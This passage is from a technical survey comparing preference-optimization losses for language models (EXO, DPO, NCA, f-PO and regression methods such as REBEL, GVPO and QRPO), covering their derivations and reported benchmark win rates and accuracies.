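Other experiments with this kind of loss did not show a decline. InfoNCA did slightly better at K = 4 than at K = 2, though its dataset had no sets larger than four. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a similar softmax loss on one preferred response and one, two or three randomly chosen others. The model's win rates were 33.7%, 33.7% and 34.4% on AlpacaEval 2, an updated version of AlpacaEval, and 60.3%, 61.5% and 61.2% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult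 user queries. Extra candidates helped a little or not at all in these results, and the drop at K = 8 remains a single observation on a small model.

### Summaries and dialogue

In their larger experiments, Ji and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B with human preferences over summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and helpful replies in conversations (Anthropic-HH). GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with the responses that labelers had chosen in the dataset and with the outputs of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The methods in the lower four rows used a reward model trained on the preferences. Best-of-128 samples 128 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without further training.

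| Method | TL;DR, against chosen (%) | TL;DR, against SFT (%) | HH, against chosen (%) | HH, against SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, from pairs | 30.5 | 57.0 | 37.0 | 58.0 |
| EXO, from pairs | 55.0 | 83.0 | 51.0 | 73.0 |
| DPO, K = 4 with scores | 41.0 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 75.5 |
| PPO | 52.0 | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 |
| EXO, K = 4 with scores | 64.0 | 88.5 | 60.0 | 83.5 |
| Best-of-128 | 60.0 | 83.5 | 63.0 | 86.0 |

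GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per comparison, with the responses shown in both orders, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap between EXO and DPO on summaries is much larger than that. EXO's lead over PPO, 12 points on summaries and 8 on dialogue, is less certain, and its differences from best-of-128 could easily be due to chance.

The two K = 4 rows are the best evidence about KL direction, because both methods were trained on the same kind of scored responses and used the same temperatures. EXO won by 23 points on summaries and 11 on dialogue. The two rows for pairs are harder to interpret because Theorem 3.2 does not cover sets of two. The losses for pairs differ mainly in how they treat misranked pairs, so a gap of 24.5 points on summaries is surprisingly large.

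One possible reason is the choice of settings. To make the comparison fair, Ji and colleagues gave DPO and EXO the same hyperparameters: β_π = 0.5, β_r = 0.1 where scores were available, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a batch size of 64 and one epoch. They support this choice with a temperature sweep for EXO on the dialogue task, but values that suit EXO may not suit DPO. They tuned PPO separately, with ten trials on the human preference datasets.

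They also held β at 0.05 and varied the split. EXO's GPT-4 win rates against the chosen dialogue responses were 57.5% at β_π = 0.05, 59.5% at 0.1, 60.0% at 0.5 and 52.0% at 1. Of these four settings, the theorem gives the gradient of J itself only at β_π = 1, which had the lowest win rate. The differences are within or close to the noise, but they show no sign that following J more exactly produced better replies.

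The largest model in the paper was ChatGLM2-6B, trained to follow instructions with 83,000 human preference pairs and 49,000 further prompts. EXO beat its closest competitor by 10% according to GPT-4 and by 5% according to human annotators, who made 900 judgments in all. Ji and colleagues leave testing on much larger models to future work.

### A family that contains both losses

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, treat DPO and EXO as minimizing different f-divergences. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio between two distributions, here π_θ/π* averaged under π*. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL and, on pairs, DPO, while f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL and EXO. Han and colleagues write the policy first, so they call DPO the reverse-KL case and EXO the forward-KL case. Like Ji and colleagues, they replace the full distributions with shares over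 K candidates and use smoothed labels for pairs.

A setting α interpolates between EXO (α = 0) and DPO (α = 1). In a sweep on Anthropic-HH with Pythia-2.8B, α = 0.1 performed best. Trained on pairs, this version won 61.5% of comparisons with the chosen summaries and 56.0% with the chosen dialogue responses. With a reward model, it won 60.0% and 63.5%. Han and colleagues copied the DPO and EXO results used for comparison from the earlier paper, so their table is not an independent test of EXO. They also misprinted one result, giving 84.5 instead of 88.5 for EXO's summaries against the SFT model.

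The experiments on standard chat benchmarks combined the α-divergence with SimPO, which replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and so needs no reference model. On AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length, the combination beat plain SimPO by 0.6 to 2.2 points across four Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B setups. Without a reference model, the loss no longer fits the reward-tilted target, so these gains are weak evidence about which direction of KL fits that target better.

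The distortion from noisy labels affects much of the family. At α = 0.1, with ε = 0.01 and q = 0.8, the best margin is 2.73, nearly the same as EXO's. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* that simplifying f-PO to preference pairs changes the optimal policy. They propose a different family, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), which fits the ratio e^(−u) to the odds that labelers reverse the preference. With sufficient capacity, every member has the same optimum as DPO, and for the pair with q = 0.8 the best margin is log 4, or 1.39. Members differ only in how heavily they weight each pair, so a method can change DPO's emphasis on easy or hard pairs without changing the target preferences.

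### Independent tests of EXO

Two other groups have compared EXO and DPO on preference pairs. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, starting both methods from the same supervised model with identical hyperparameters. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared their own method with ten baselines, including EXO. They searched over seven learning rates, ran three random seeds and used a Mistral model as the judge. The table gives win rates, with standard deviations where available. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard win rates are against GPT-4.

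| Test | DPO (%) | EXO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues: Pythia-2.8B, HH, against chosen | 37.0 | 51.0 |
| Kim and colleagues: Pythia-2.8B, HH, against chosen | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues: Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 21.8 ± 4.1 |
| Same model, Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 30.6 ± 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 26.5 ± 3.3 |
| Same model, Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 52.9 ± 5.0 |
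| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 64.8 ± 1.7 |
| Same model, Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 74.9 ± 0.8 |

EXO scored about the same in both tests on Anthropic-HH, but DPO did much better in the second, which shrank the gap from 14 points to 1. Kim and colleagues followed the setup of the original DPO paper, which uses a default β of 0.1, while Ji and colleagues used 0.5 for DPO. An unfavorable β for DPO is therefore a plausible explanation, but the tests also used different data. One used single-turn prompts, and the other used multi-turn conversations from the helpfulness subset. Against the SFT model's answers in the second test, DPO scored 71.5% and EXO 70.5%.

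The same experiment gives some evidence that EXO concentrates the policy more. The entropy of its outputs was 2.32, compared with 2.80 for DPO and 3.51 for the supervised model, and its answers to a prompt were more similar to one another.

In tests by Chen, Liu and colleagues, EXO's average was lower than DPO's for both models that started from plain supervised fine-tuning, although the Mistral results varied too much between seeds to support a firm conclusion. Both models trained on Nectar, a dataset of responses written by various other language models, whereas EXO's derivation assumes responses from the reference policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on its own responses, and there the two methods scored about the same. The mismatch in the data may have hurt EXO on the other two models, but the models and prompts also differed.

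Both groups tested the pairwise loss, which has the least theoretical support and the problem with noisy labels. Neither repeated the K = 4 comparison with a reward model, where EXO's advantage over the forward fit is easiest to attribute to the direction of KL. The closest later evidence comes from a comparison of the two directions in listwise policy optimization. The reverse version there uses the same divergence as EXO but on fresh samples, and the forward version usually had the higher Pass@k.

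## How does noise-contrastive alignment keep good responses from losing probability?

Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), the companion loss to InfoNCA, scores each response separately, so a fall in the chosen response's probability can raise the loss even when the rejected response's probability falls further. DPO, softmax matching and EXO constrain only differences between log-ratios, so their losses don't change if training lowers every log-ratio in a candidate set by the same amount.

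### Telling target samples from reference samples

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, fits a probability model without computing its normalizing sum. It mixes real data with samples from a known noise distribution and trains a classifier to tell them apart. With equal amounts of each, the best classifier's log-odds equal the log of the ratio of the data density to the noise density. Adding the log noise density to these log-odds gives the log data density.

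Chen and colleagues use the reference policy as the noise and the reward-tilted target as the data. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a response y comes from π* or π_ref. By Bayes' rule,

P(target | y) = π*(y)/(π*(y) + π_ref(y)) = σ( log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) ).

The policy's predicted probability is σ(s), where s = β_π·ℓ(y) is the scaled log-ratio. The target log-ratio is log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. The log Z term cancels when InfoNCA compares several responses, but it remains when each response is classified on its own, so the policy has to learn the level of each log-ratio as well as the differences between them.

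As with InfoNCA, training reweights available responses and estimates Z from the K candidates. The loss for one set is

L_NCA = −Σ [ w_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i) ].

The first term raises responses in proportion to their reward shares, and the second lowers all of them. The two balance at s_i = log(K·w_i). For the four scored responses used earlier, with β_r = 0.2 and β_π = 1, this gives:

| Reward | Target weight | Best log-ratio under NCA | Change in probability from the reference |
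|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.681 | 1.00 | × 2.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.251 | 0.00 | × 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | −1.50 | × 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | −3.00 | × 0.05 |

NCA produces the same gaps between the four log-ratios as softmax matching, but the softmax matching loss doesn't change if all four shift by the same amount. NCA protects a response from losing probability only if its weight exceeds 1/K. At β_r = 0.01, the default on UltraFeedback, NCA therefore initially pushes down an answer that scores half a point below the best as hard as it pushes down a terrible one.

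### Pairs and the log 2 ceiling

For a preference pair, K = 2 and β_r tends to 0, so the chosen response gets all the weight:

L = −log σ(s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_l).

The derivative for the chosen response is zero when σ(s_w) = 2/3, so s_w settles at log 2, or about 0.69. The only term for the rejected response lowers s_l, so s_l keeps falling, though the gradient shrinks as σ(s_l) approaches zero.

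The table compares the pushes on the two scaled log-ratios. The last three rows all have a margin of 3, so DPO's pushes are the same in each.

| s_w | s_l | DPO, chosen / rejected | NCA, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.25 / −0.25 |
| −2 | −5 | +0.05 / −0.05 | +0.82 / −0.003 |
| 0.69 | −2.31 | +0.05 / −0.05 | 0 / −0.05 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.05 / −0.05 | −0.32 / −0.13 |

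NCA's first step is half the size of DPO's. The two methods behave differently once the chosen response has lost probability. In the second row, DPO barely updates on the pair, while NCA pushes the chosen response's probability back up.

The ceiling applies to s_w, so the log-probability can rise by up to log 2/β_π. At β_π = 0.1 that is 6.9 nats, which makes the whole response about 1,000 times more likely but raises the typical token's probability by only 2.3% if the response has 300 tokens. At β_π = 0.01 the ceiling is 69 nats, or 26% per token. An answer whose log-probability starts above −69 can't reach this ceiling, because no probability exceeds 1, so NCA never stops pushing its probability up.

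### Can the policy reach the optimum?

Chen and colleagues prove that NCA's best policy is π* if capacity is unlimited. Their proof lets s be any function, but a language model's probabilities must sum to 1, which restricts s. The optimum requires e^s to average 1 under the reference. When β_π = 1, this holds because the average is Σ π_θ(y) = 1. When β_π is below 1, the average is below 1 for every policy except the reference itself, so a model of any size cannot reach the stated optimum unless the target is the reference.

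Ma and Collins (2018) show in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that the single-response form of NCE reliably recovers the true distribution only if the scores can absorb log Z(x) for every prompt x. The ranking form, which InfoNCA uses, doesn't need this condition.

The error can be large. In the earlier example, where 10% of the reference's responses are good, the target gives good responses 94% of the probability. NCA with the exact Z also reaches 94% when β_r = 0.2 and β_π = 1, but its best policy gives them only about 67% when β_r = 1 and β_π = 0.2, which should define the same target. Softmax matching reaches 94% in both settings.

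Small candidate sets add a second error. When β_π = 1 and the reference supplies the responses, NCA's best policy is the same as weighted imitation's, which gives good responses 34% probability at K = 4.

For pairs, this has a simple interpretation. Let p_w(y) and p_l(y) be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the data. Averaged over many pairs, the pairwise loss is smallest when

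e^s = p_w(y) / [½p_w(y) + ½p_l(y)].

If both responses come from the reference, the denominator is π_ref. With β_π = 1, the optimal policy is then p_w, the distribution of chosen responses, which is also the optimum of supervised fine-tuning on those responses. So on pairs, the theory gives little reason to expect NCA to fit the reward-tilted target better than DPO does.

### The UltraInteract experiment

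Chen and colleagues compared the pairwise losses on UltraInteract, a dataset that Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. It contains about 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect steps or solutions in mathematics, programming and logic. Models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 generated these responses, so the data don't come from the reference policy.

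The 7B model was the general chat model from the UltraFeedback experiment. The larger Mixtral-8×7B first received supervised training on UltraInteract's preferred responses. Both models then trained for one epoch on pairs from UltraInteract and UltraFeedback, with β_π = 0.1 for DPO and NCA. The table shows percent accuracy on six of the eight tests and the average over all eight.

| Test | 7B before | DPO | NCA | 8×7B before | DPO | NCA |
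|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| GSM-Plus (arithmetic) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| BBH (general reasoning) | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
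| **Average of eight** | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

On the larger model, NCA leads DPO mostly because DPO lowered the score by 6.2 points, while NCA raised it by 1.6. On the smaller model, NCA raised the score by 11.2 points, but 86% of that gain came from SVAMP and ASDiv. The smaller model had not had supervised training on UltraInteract, and NCA may have made up for this by raising the probability of the chosen answers. A baseline that only imitates the chosen answers would test this, but the experiment doesn't include one.

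The likelihood curves match the theory. Preferred responses became less likely during DPO and more likely during NCA. Chen and colleagues suggest that this difference explains NCA's advantage in reasoning, where the preferred response is often the ground-truth answer.

Yuan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the NCA paper, found similar results with their own Eurus models. The 7B version averaged 46.5% on twelve tests before preference training, 44.5% after DPO, 48.1% after NCA and 48.8% after KTO, another method that evaluates responses individually. At 70B, DPO failed as its implicit rewards fell toward minus infinity, while NCA raised the average from 57.1% to 59.0%. Yuan and colleagues argue that falling probabilities matter more in reasoning because correct answers are far fewer than incorrect ones.

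Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and code, where good answers are rare and staying close to them matters. They think DPO may suit summarization or role-playing better, because the data for those tasks record relative preferences and contain no "golden" answers. They also suggest trying NCA when DPO is unstable, since DPO sometimes collapsed in their sweeps and NCA did not.

### A better fit, or closeness to the chosen answers?

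Adding an ordinary likelihood term to DPO is a more direct way to hold up the chosen answers. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, using Llama-2-70B-Chat and GSM8K. They sampled 30 solutions per problem, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained on

L_DPO − α·log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w|, with α = 1,

where |y_w| is the answer's length. After one round, accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO and 65.2% for imitating the correct solutions alone. Imitation followed by DPO reached only 60.3%. The chosen solutions gained probability with the extra term and lost it without.

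This result suggests that much of NCA's benefit could come from keeping the probability of chosen answers from falling, since a term with no noise-contrastive derivation has a similar effect. But imitation alone fell well short, and it raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, so pushing down rejected answers matters too.

The likelihood term has no ceiling like log 2. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes it as a forward KL from the chosen responses to the model. According to the paper, the term's weight stays fixed while DPO's shrinks, so the term increasingly dominates and can cause overfitting.

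Making chosen responses more likely doesn't always improve performance. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), adding the term to repeated rounds of DPO lowered mathematics performance, even though it kept the chosen responses more probable. Partway through the third round, their average log-probability was −126 with the term and −166 without it. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) similarly finds that performance often peaks at intermediate likelihoods.

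Yuan and colleagues also have evidence that absolute levels help for another reason. They trained a reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus terms that push chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it. Removing those terms cut its accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 87.0% to 77.5%. A reward model generates no text, so the terms can't have improved its accuracy by preserving the probability of good answers.

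Comparisons on other reasoning data are mixed. *BPO* (2025), which isn't about Bregman losses, reports average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B of 44.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 41.0% with DPO and 43.6% with Cal-DPO, which also fixes the level of each log-ratio. But in *PORT* (2024), which tuned each method separately, DPO scored 58.9% on GSM8K and KTO scored 54.6%.

Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, including NCA. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and repeated the comparison on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion. After tuning, every alternative performed about the same as DPO or worse. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for NCA and DPO on UltraInteract,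 so their result may show mainly that NCA still works at settings where DPO breaks down.

### Density-ratio successors

Later methods also treat preference training as estimating a ratio of probabilities, but they differ in whether they fix the level of that ratio. The Bregman losses of Kim and colleagues match only the ratio between two responses, so, like DPO, they let the probabilities of both responses rise or fall together. Their best version won 57.0% of comparisons with the preferred dialogue responses in Anthropic-HH, against 48.5% for DPO, and its outputs had higher entropy (3.01 against 2.80). A loss can therefore improve on DPO, at least in dialogue, without fixing the level of the chosen response's probability.

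That version uses a setting λ to control how much it emphasizes confidently ranked pairs. For a pair with margin u, the gradient pushes the margin up with strength (e^(−(1+λ)u) + e^(λu))/4. This strength equals DPO's value of one half at the start, when u = 0, but if λ is above zero it eventually grows with the margin instead of fading. In that case, the loss has no lower bound on unanimous labels, so training has to stop early or rely on conflicting pairs to limit the margins. *TokenRatio* (2026) applies the same kind of matching at each token.

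*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) instead estimates the ratio of the preferred to the non-preferred data distribution, p_w/p_l, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. This ratio is infinite for any response that appears only in the preferred data. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) attributes unstable training to this divergence and replaces the denominator with a mixture of both distributions, which keeps the ratio bounded. Pairwise NCA fits this ratio with an equal mixture. The ratio then has an upper bound of 2, which gives the log 2 ceiling.

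## Can a policy be fitted by regressing log-ratios on reward differences?

Apart from IPO, the losses so far pass rewards or labels through a logistic or softmax function before comparing them with the policy. Regression methods compare the two directly. As in the derivation of DPO, β log Z cancels when we take the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which leaves

β·(ℓ*(y₁) − ℓ*(y₂)) = r(y₁) − r(y₂),

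where ℓ* is the log-ratio of π*. With β = 0.1 and rewards of 1.0 and 0.7, the two log-ratios should differ by 3 nats. Training should therefore make the first response about 20 times as likely, relative to the second, as it was under the reference. The regression loss squares the policy's error on this requirement:

L_reg = E[ ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) )² ].

The responses come from a sampling distribution μ, which can be a fixed dataset, the reference policy or the current policy. The loss needs numerical rewards but doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model.

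For the pair with rewards of 1.0 and 0.7, the table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the probability of the first response and pushes down that of the second, omitting constant factors. DPO uses only a label marking the first response as the winner.

| ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ (nats) | Regression | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | +1.5 | +0.77 |
| 0 | +0.3 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.43 |
| 18 | −1.5 | +0.14 |

Regression stops changing the policy once the difference in log-ratios is correct, and reverses the update if the difference overshoots, whereas DPO with a single label per pair keeps increasing the difference indefinitely. The regression gradient grows without limit as the error grows, which causes problems with long responses.

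### Why the target is the only minimizer

Let δ(y) = r(y) − β·ℓ(y), so that L_reg is the average of (δ(y₁) − δ(y₂))². Suppose that μ draws the two responses independently and can produce every response that the reference can. The loss is never negative, and it is zero for π*. If it is zero for some other policy π, then δ must have the same value c for every response, so

π(y) = π_ref(y)·e^((r(y) − c)/β).

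These probabilities must sum to 1, so e^(c/β) equals Z and π equals π*. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for any finite reward function.

The proof uses the sum over all responses, so it fails if μ leaves some out. The loss then determines the ratios among the responses in the data but not their total probability. The proof also assumes that the policy can represent π*. If it can't, the loss stays above zero, and the best fit depends on μ.

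### The sampler decides which errors count

For independent draws, the average squared difference is twice the variance. Since δ(y) = β log Z − β log(π_θ(y)/π*(y)), and the first term is the same for every response,

L_reg = 2β²·Var_μ[ log(π_θ(y)/π*(y)) ].

The loss is zero when π_θ/π* is constant. Write g for log(π_θ/π*) and ḡ for its average under μ. If μ doesn't depend on θ, the gradient of half the variance is

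E_μ[ (g − ḡ)·∇log π_θ ].

If μ is the current policy and we treat the samples as fixed when differentiating, ḡ drops out because the average of ∇log π_θ under π_θ is zero. This leaves E[g·∇log π_θ], which is the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π*). The gradient of L_reg is 4β² times as large, so regression on fresh samples from the policy follows the reverse-KL gradient. *GVPO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that the KL-regularized policy gradient is a special case of its regression gradient.

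The same squared loss gives different policies with other samplers. The table shows the results for the three-response example (rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C) with β = 1.

| Source of the responses | θ | Probability of B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C only | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.85 |
| Reference policy | −0.50 | 0.506 | 1.20 |
| Target | −0.58 | 0.533 | 1.23 |
| Current policy, resampled at every step | −1.00 | 0.664 | 1.42 |

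The first row matches DPO's result on the same pairs, and the last row is the reverse-KL fit. Sampling from the target π* gives a result close to, but not the same as, the forward-KL fit (θ = −0.68), so regression on samples from π* is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL.

The contrast is sharper in the two-token example. If a policy chooses its tokens independently, its log-probabilities are sums of one term per token, which cannot represent whether the tokens match. Regression on samples from the reference or the target therefore gives the uniform policy, which produces bad responses half the time. With samples from the current policy, any small imbalance grows until nearly all the probability is on 00 or on 11. Whether regression is mass-covering or mode-seeking therefore depends on the sampler.

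### Regression on pairs

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) turns the pairwise loss into a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy π_t and one from a base distribution, which can be a fixed dataset or π_t itself. It scores both responses and fits the next policy by regression, with π_t as the reference. The target therefore changes every round and gets sharper, as in target policy optimization. Gao and colleagues also show that a single Gauss-Newton step, a standard approximation for least-squares problems, reproduces the natural policy gradient.

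Their main experiment trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones on 600 prompts, and the table gives win rates averaged over three seeds.

| Model size | DPO (%) | Iterative DPO (%) | PPO (%) | REBEL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8B | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |

Standard deviations were between 1.3 and 1.8 points. The comparison with iterative DPO is the most informative, because iterative DPO also trains on fresh samples scored by the reward model and differs only in using the DPO loss instead of the squared loss. REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points suggests that the size of the reward difference contains useful information that is lost in a win-or-lose label. REBEL also moved slightly further from the supervised model, with a KL divergence of 32.6 against 29.7 at 1.4B and 29.0 against 28.1 at 2.8B,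 but the difference in KL seems too small to explain the lead.

The advantage was smaller in a second test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on the same pairs, each made up of the best and worst of five samples. REBEL scored 48.3% on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.9% for DPO, but the two were almost equal on Arena-Hard (34.5% and 34.0%). Two more rounds of REBEL raised the AlpacaEval score to about 50% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to about 30%. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts.

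Fisch and colleagues use the same loss with a fixed dataset and a fixed reference, and call it reward model distillation. They first train a reward model on the preference data, then train the policy until its implicit reward differences match the reward model's. This method needs the separate reward model that DPO removed, but developers can score the whole dataset once in advance, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy. A trained reward model gives finite scores, so the method also avoids DPO's push toward infinite margins on unanimous labels.

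Errors in the reward model now carry over to the policy. To limit this, Fisch and colleagues train several reward models and aim for a policy that does well even under the least favorable one. In practice, the loss for each batch uses whichever reward model the policy already fits best and adds a penalty proportional to KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This penalty changes the target and is not a forward-KL fit to π*.

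Fisch and colleagues tested this on summarization with PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model. They relabeled the data with a reward model trained on human preferences and treated its labels as correct. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The reward model tended to score longer summaries higher, so the sets that favored short ones were misleading. When longer summaries won half the time or less, every distilled version beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble usually did best. Its five reward models were trained on subsets with different length biases, and the one that best matched the policy often had the opposite bias to the training data. On helpful dialogue without an added bias, the gains nearly vanished. The ensemble won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%, while distillation from a single reward model won and lost 48.2% each.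 The method therefore seems most useful when a developer can guess how the preference data are biased and build the ensemble accordingly.

### IPO's constant target

IPO also minimizes a squared error in log-ratio differences, but its target is the constant 1/(2τ) for every labeled pair. Fisch and colleagues describe it as the special case of distillation in which the winner of each pair has reward 1 and the loser has reward 0. The reward of a response then depends on which pair it appears in, so the targets can conflict.

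Suppose three responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the target log-ratio differences in reward regression are 3 and 5 nats between neighbors and 8 between the best and the worst, and one policy can satisfy all three. In IPO with τ = 0.1, the target is 5 nats for every pair. If the data contain only the two neighboring pairs, the best fit separates the best and worst responses by 10 nats. Adding a label that prefers the best response to the worst shrinks that separation to 6.7 nats, even though the label confirms the ranking. Fisch and colleagues prove that this happens for chains of any length.

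Labeling each pair several times reduces the problem. If 80% of labelers prefer y₁, the opposing labels partly cancel, and the best-fitting log-ratio difference falls to 60% of the constant. With many labels, IPO in effect regresses on how often a response wins, which still differs from its reward.

### Regression on groups

Group variance policy optimization (GVPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, extends the pairwise loss to K responses. It pushes response k in proportion to

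(r_k − r̄) − β(ℓ_k − ℓ̄),

where r̄ and ℓ̄ are averages over the group. The pushes sum to zero within each group, so any constant added to all the rewards, including β log Z, has no effect. For the four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the first pushes are +0.375, +0.175, −0.125 and −0.425. They have the same proportions as EXO's, but EXO also multiplies each push by the response's policy share. GVPO has no such factor, and its correction gets stronger as the error grows. But if the group comes from the current policy, a response that the policy rarely produces is rarely in the group, and the factor returns through the sampling.

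Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimum over all policies is unique, and they present this as a guarantee of convergence to the optimal policy. The theorem doesn't show that gradient training of a neural network will reach that minimum. Their algorithm also uses the previous policy as its reference, so the minimum changes every round, as in REBEL.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with five samples per prompt and β = 0.1, GVPO scored 20.7% on AIME 2024 and 83.8% on MATH500, two sets of competition math problems. GRPO, with the settings from its original paper, scored 14.8% and 80.0%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter version with ten random seeds, and GVPO led by 2.0 points on AIME and by 0.6 to 1.4 points on the other four tests. The 7B results have no error bars, so the larger gaps there may partly reflect chance.

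Expanding the squared loss gives a reward term, a term that penalizes the variance of log π_θ within the group, and a term that favors covariance between log π_θ and the old policy's log-probabilities. An ablation removed the last two terms, separately and together. Removing only the variance term leaves a loss that favors making likely responses ever more likely, and without the covariance term, the loss flattens the sampled responses toward equal probability. Either change made the model produce incoherent text and score zero on all five tests. With both terms removed, the model learned for a while and then diverged, with a score of 73.0% on MATH500.

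The loss doesn't require samples from the current policy, so GVPO can reuse old responses without importance weights, which can become extremely large. Mixing in old responses did little harm in a test on the 1.5B model. *GVPO++* (2026) extends the method to on-policy distillation, in which a model generates samples and learns from a teacher's judgment of them.

### Regression on single responses

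Much feedback, such as a thumbs-up from a user, rates a single response. Without a second response to the same prompt, subtraction can't cancel β log Z, so a regression method has to learn or calculate it.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, learn it. Their method, direct reward optimization (DRO), trains a second network V(x) alongside the policy and minimizes the average of

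( r(x,y) − V(x) − β·ℓ(x,y) )².

The uniqueness proof also applies here. If the loss is zero for every response, V(x) must equal β log Z(x) because probabilities sum to 1. Until then, errors in V affect training. If V is 0.1 too low and β = 0.1, every target log-ratio is 1 nat too high, which puts upward pressure on the probability of every response in the dataset, good or bad. Such an error would average out of the gradient with fresh samples from the policy, as ḡ did above, but it doesn't with a fixed dataset. V therefore does more than reduce variance, unlike a baseline in reinforcement learning.

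Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models, an older encoder-decoder family, on single scored responses from UltraFeedback, and used PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. In shorter runs, DRO beat the supervised model in 76.6% of comparisons when the value function V had its own network and could vary within a batch, 72.1% when V was a single value for the whole batch, and under 58% when V shared a network with the policy. These results favor learning V with a separate network and letting it vary within a batch, but they don't include a comparison with DPO.

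*FlowRL* (2025) applies a related idea to reasoning. It uses flow balancing, a technique from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. In its usual form, flow balancing also squares the error in a log-probability equation and learns log Z together with the policy. *FlowRL* reports average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on mathematics benchmarks, and attributes them to matching the whole reward distribution instead of maximizing reward. The variance result is a reason for caution about that explanation, because with fresh samples and the usual target, a squared loss of this kind has the same expected gradient as KL-regularized reward maximization. Any difference must then come from the target, older samples, or details of the optimization.

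Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate the normalizer exactly by changing the reward. Estimating Z from samples is hopeless when β is small. They calculate that it would take about 10⁴⁰ samples at β = 0.1 if rewards followed a standard normal distribution, because rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean dominate the average. Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, quantiles under the reference are uniform between 0 and 1, so

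Z = ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77, so a response at the 77th percentile should keep its reference probability. The median response should fall to about 7% of its reference probability, and the best should become 10 times as likely. The target policy puts 63% of its probability on the top tenth of the reference policy's responses.

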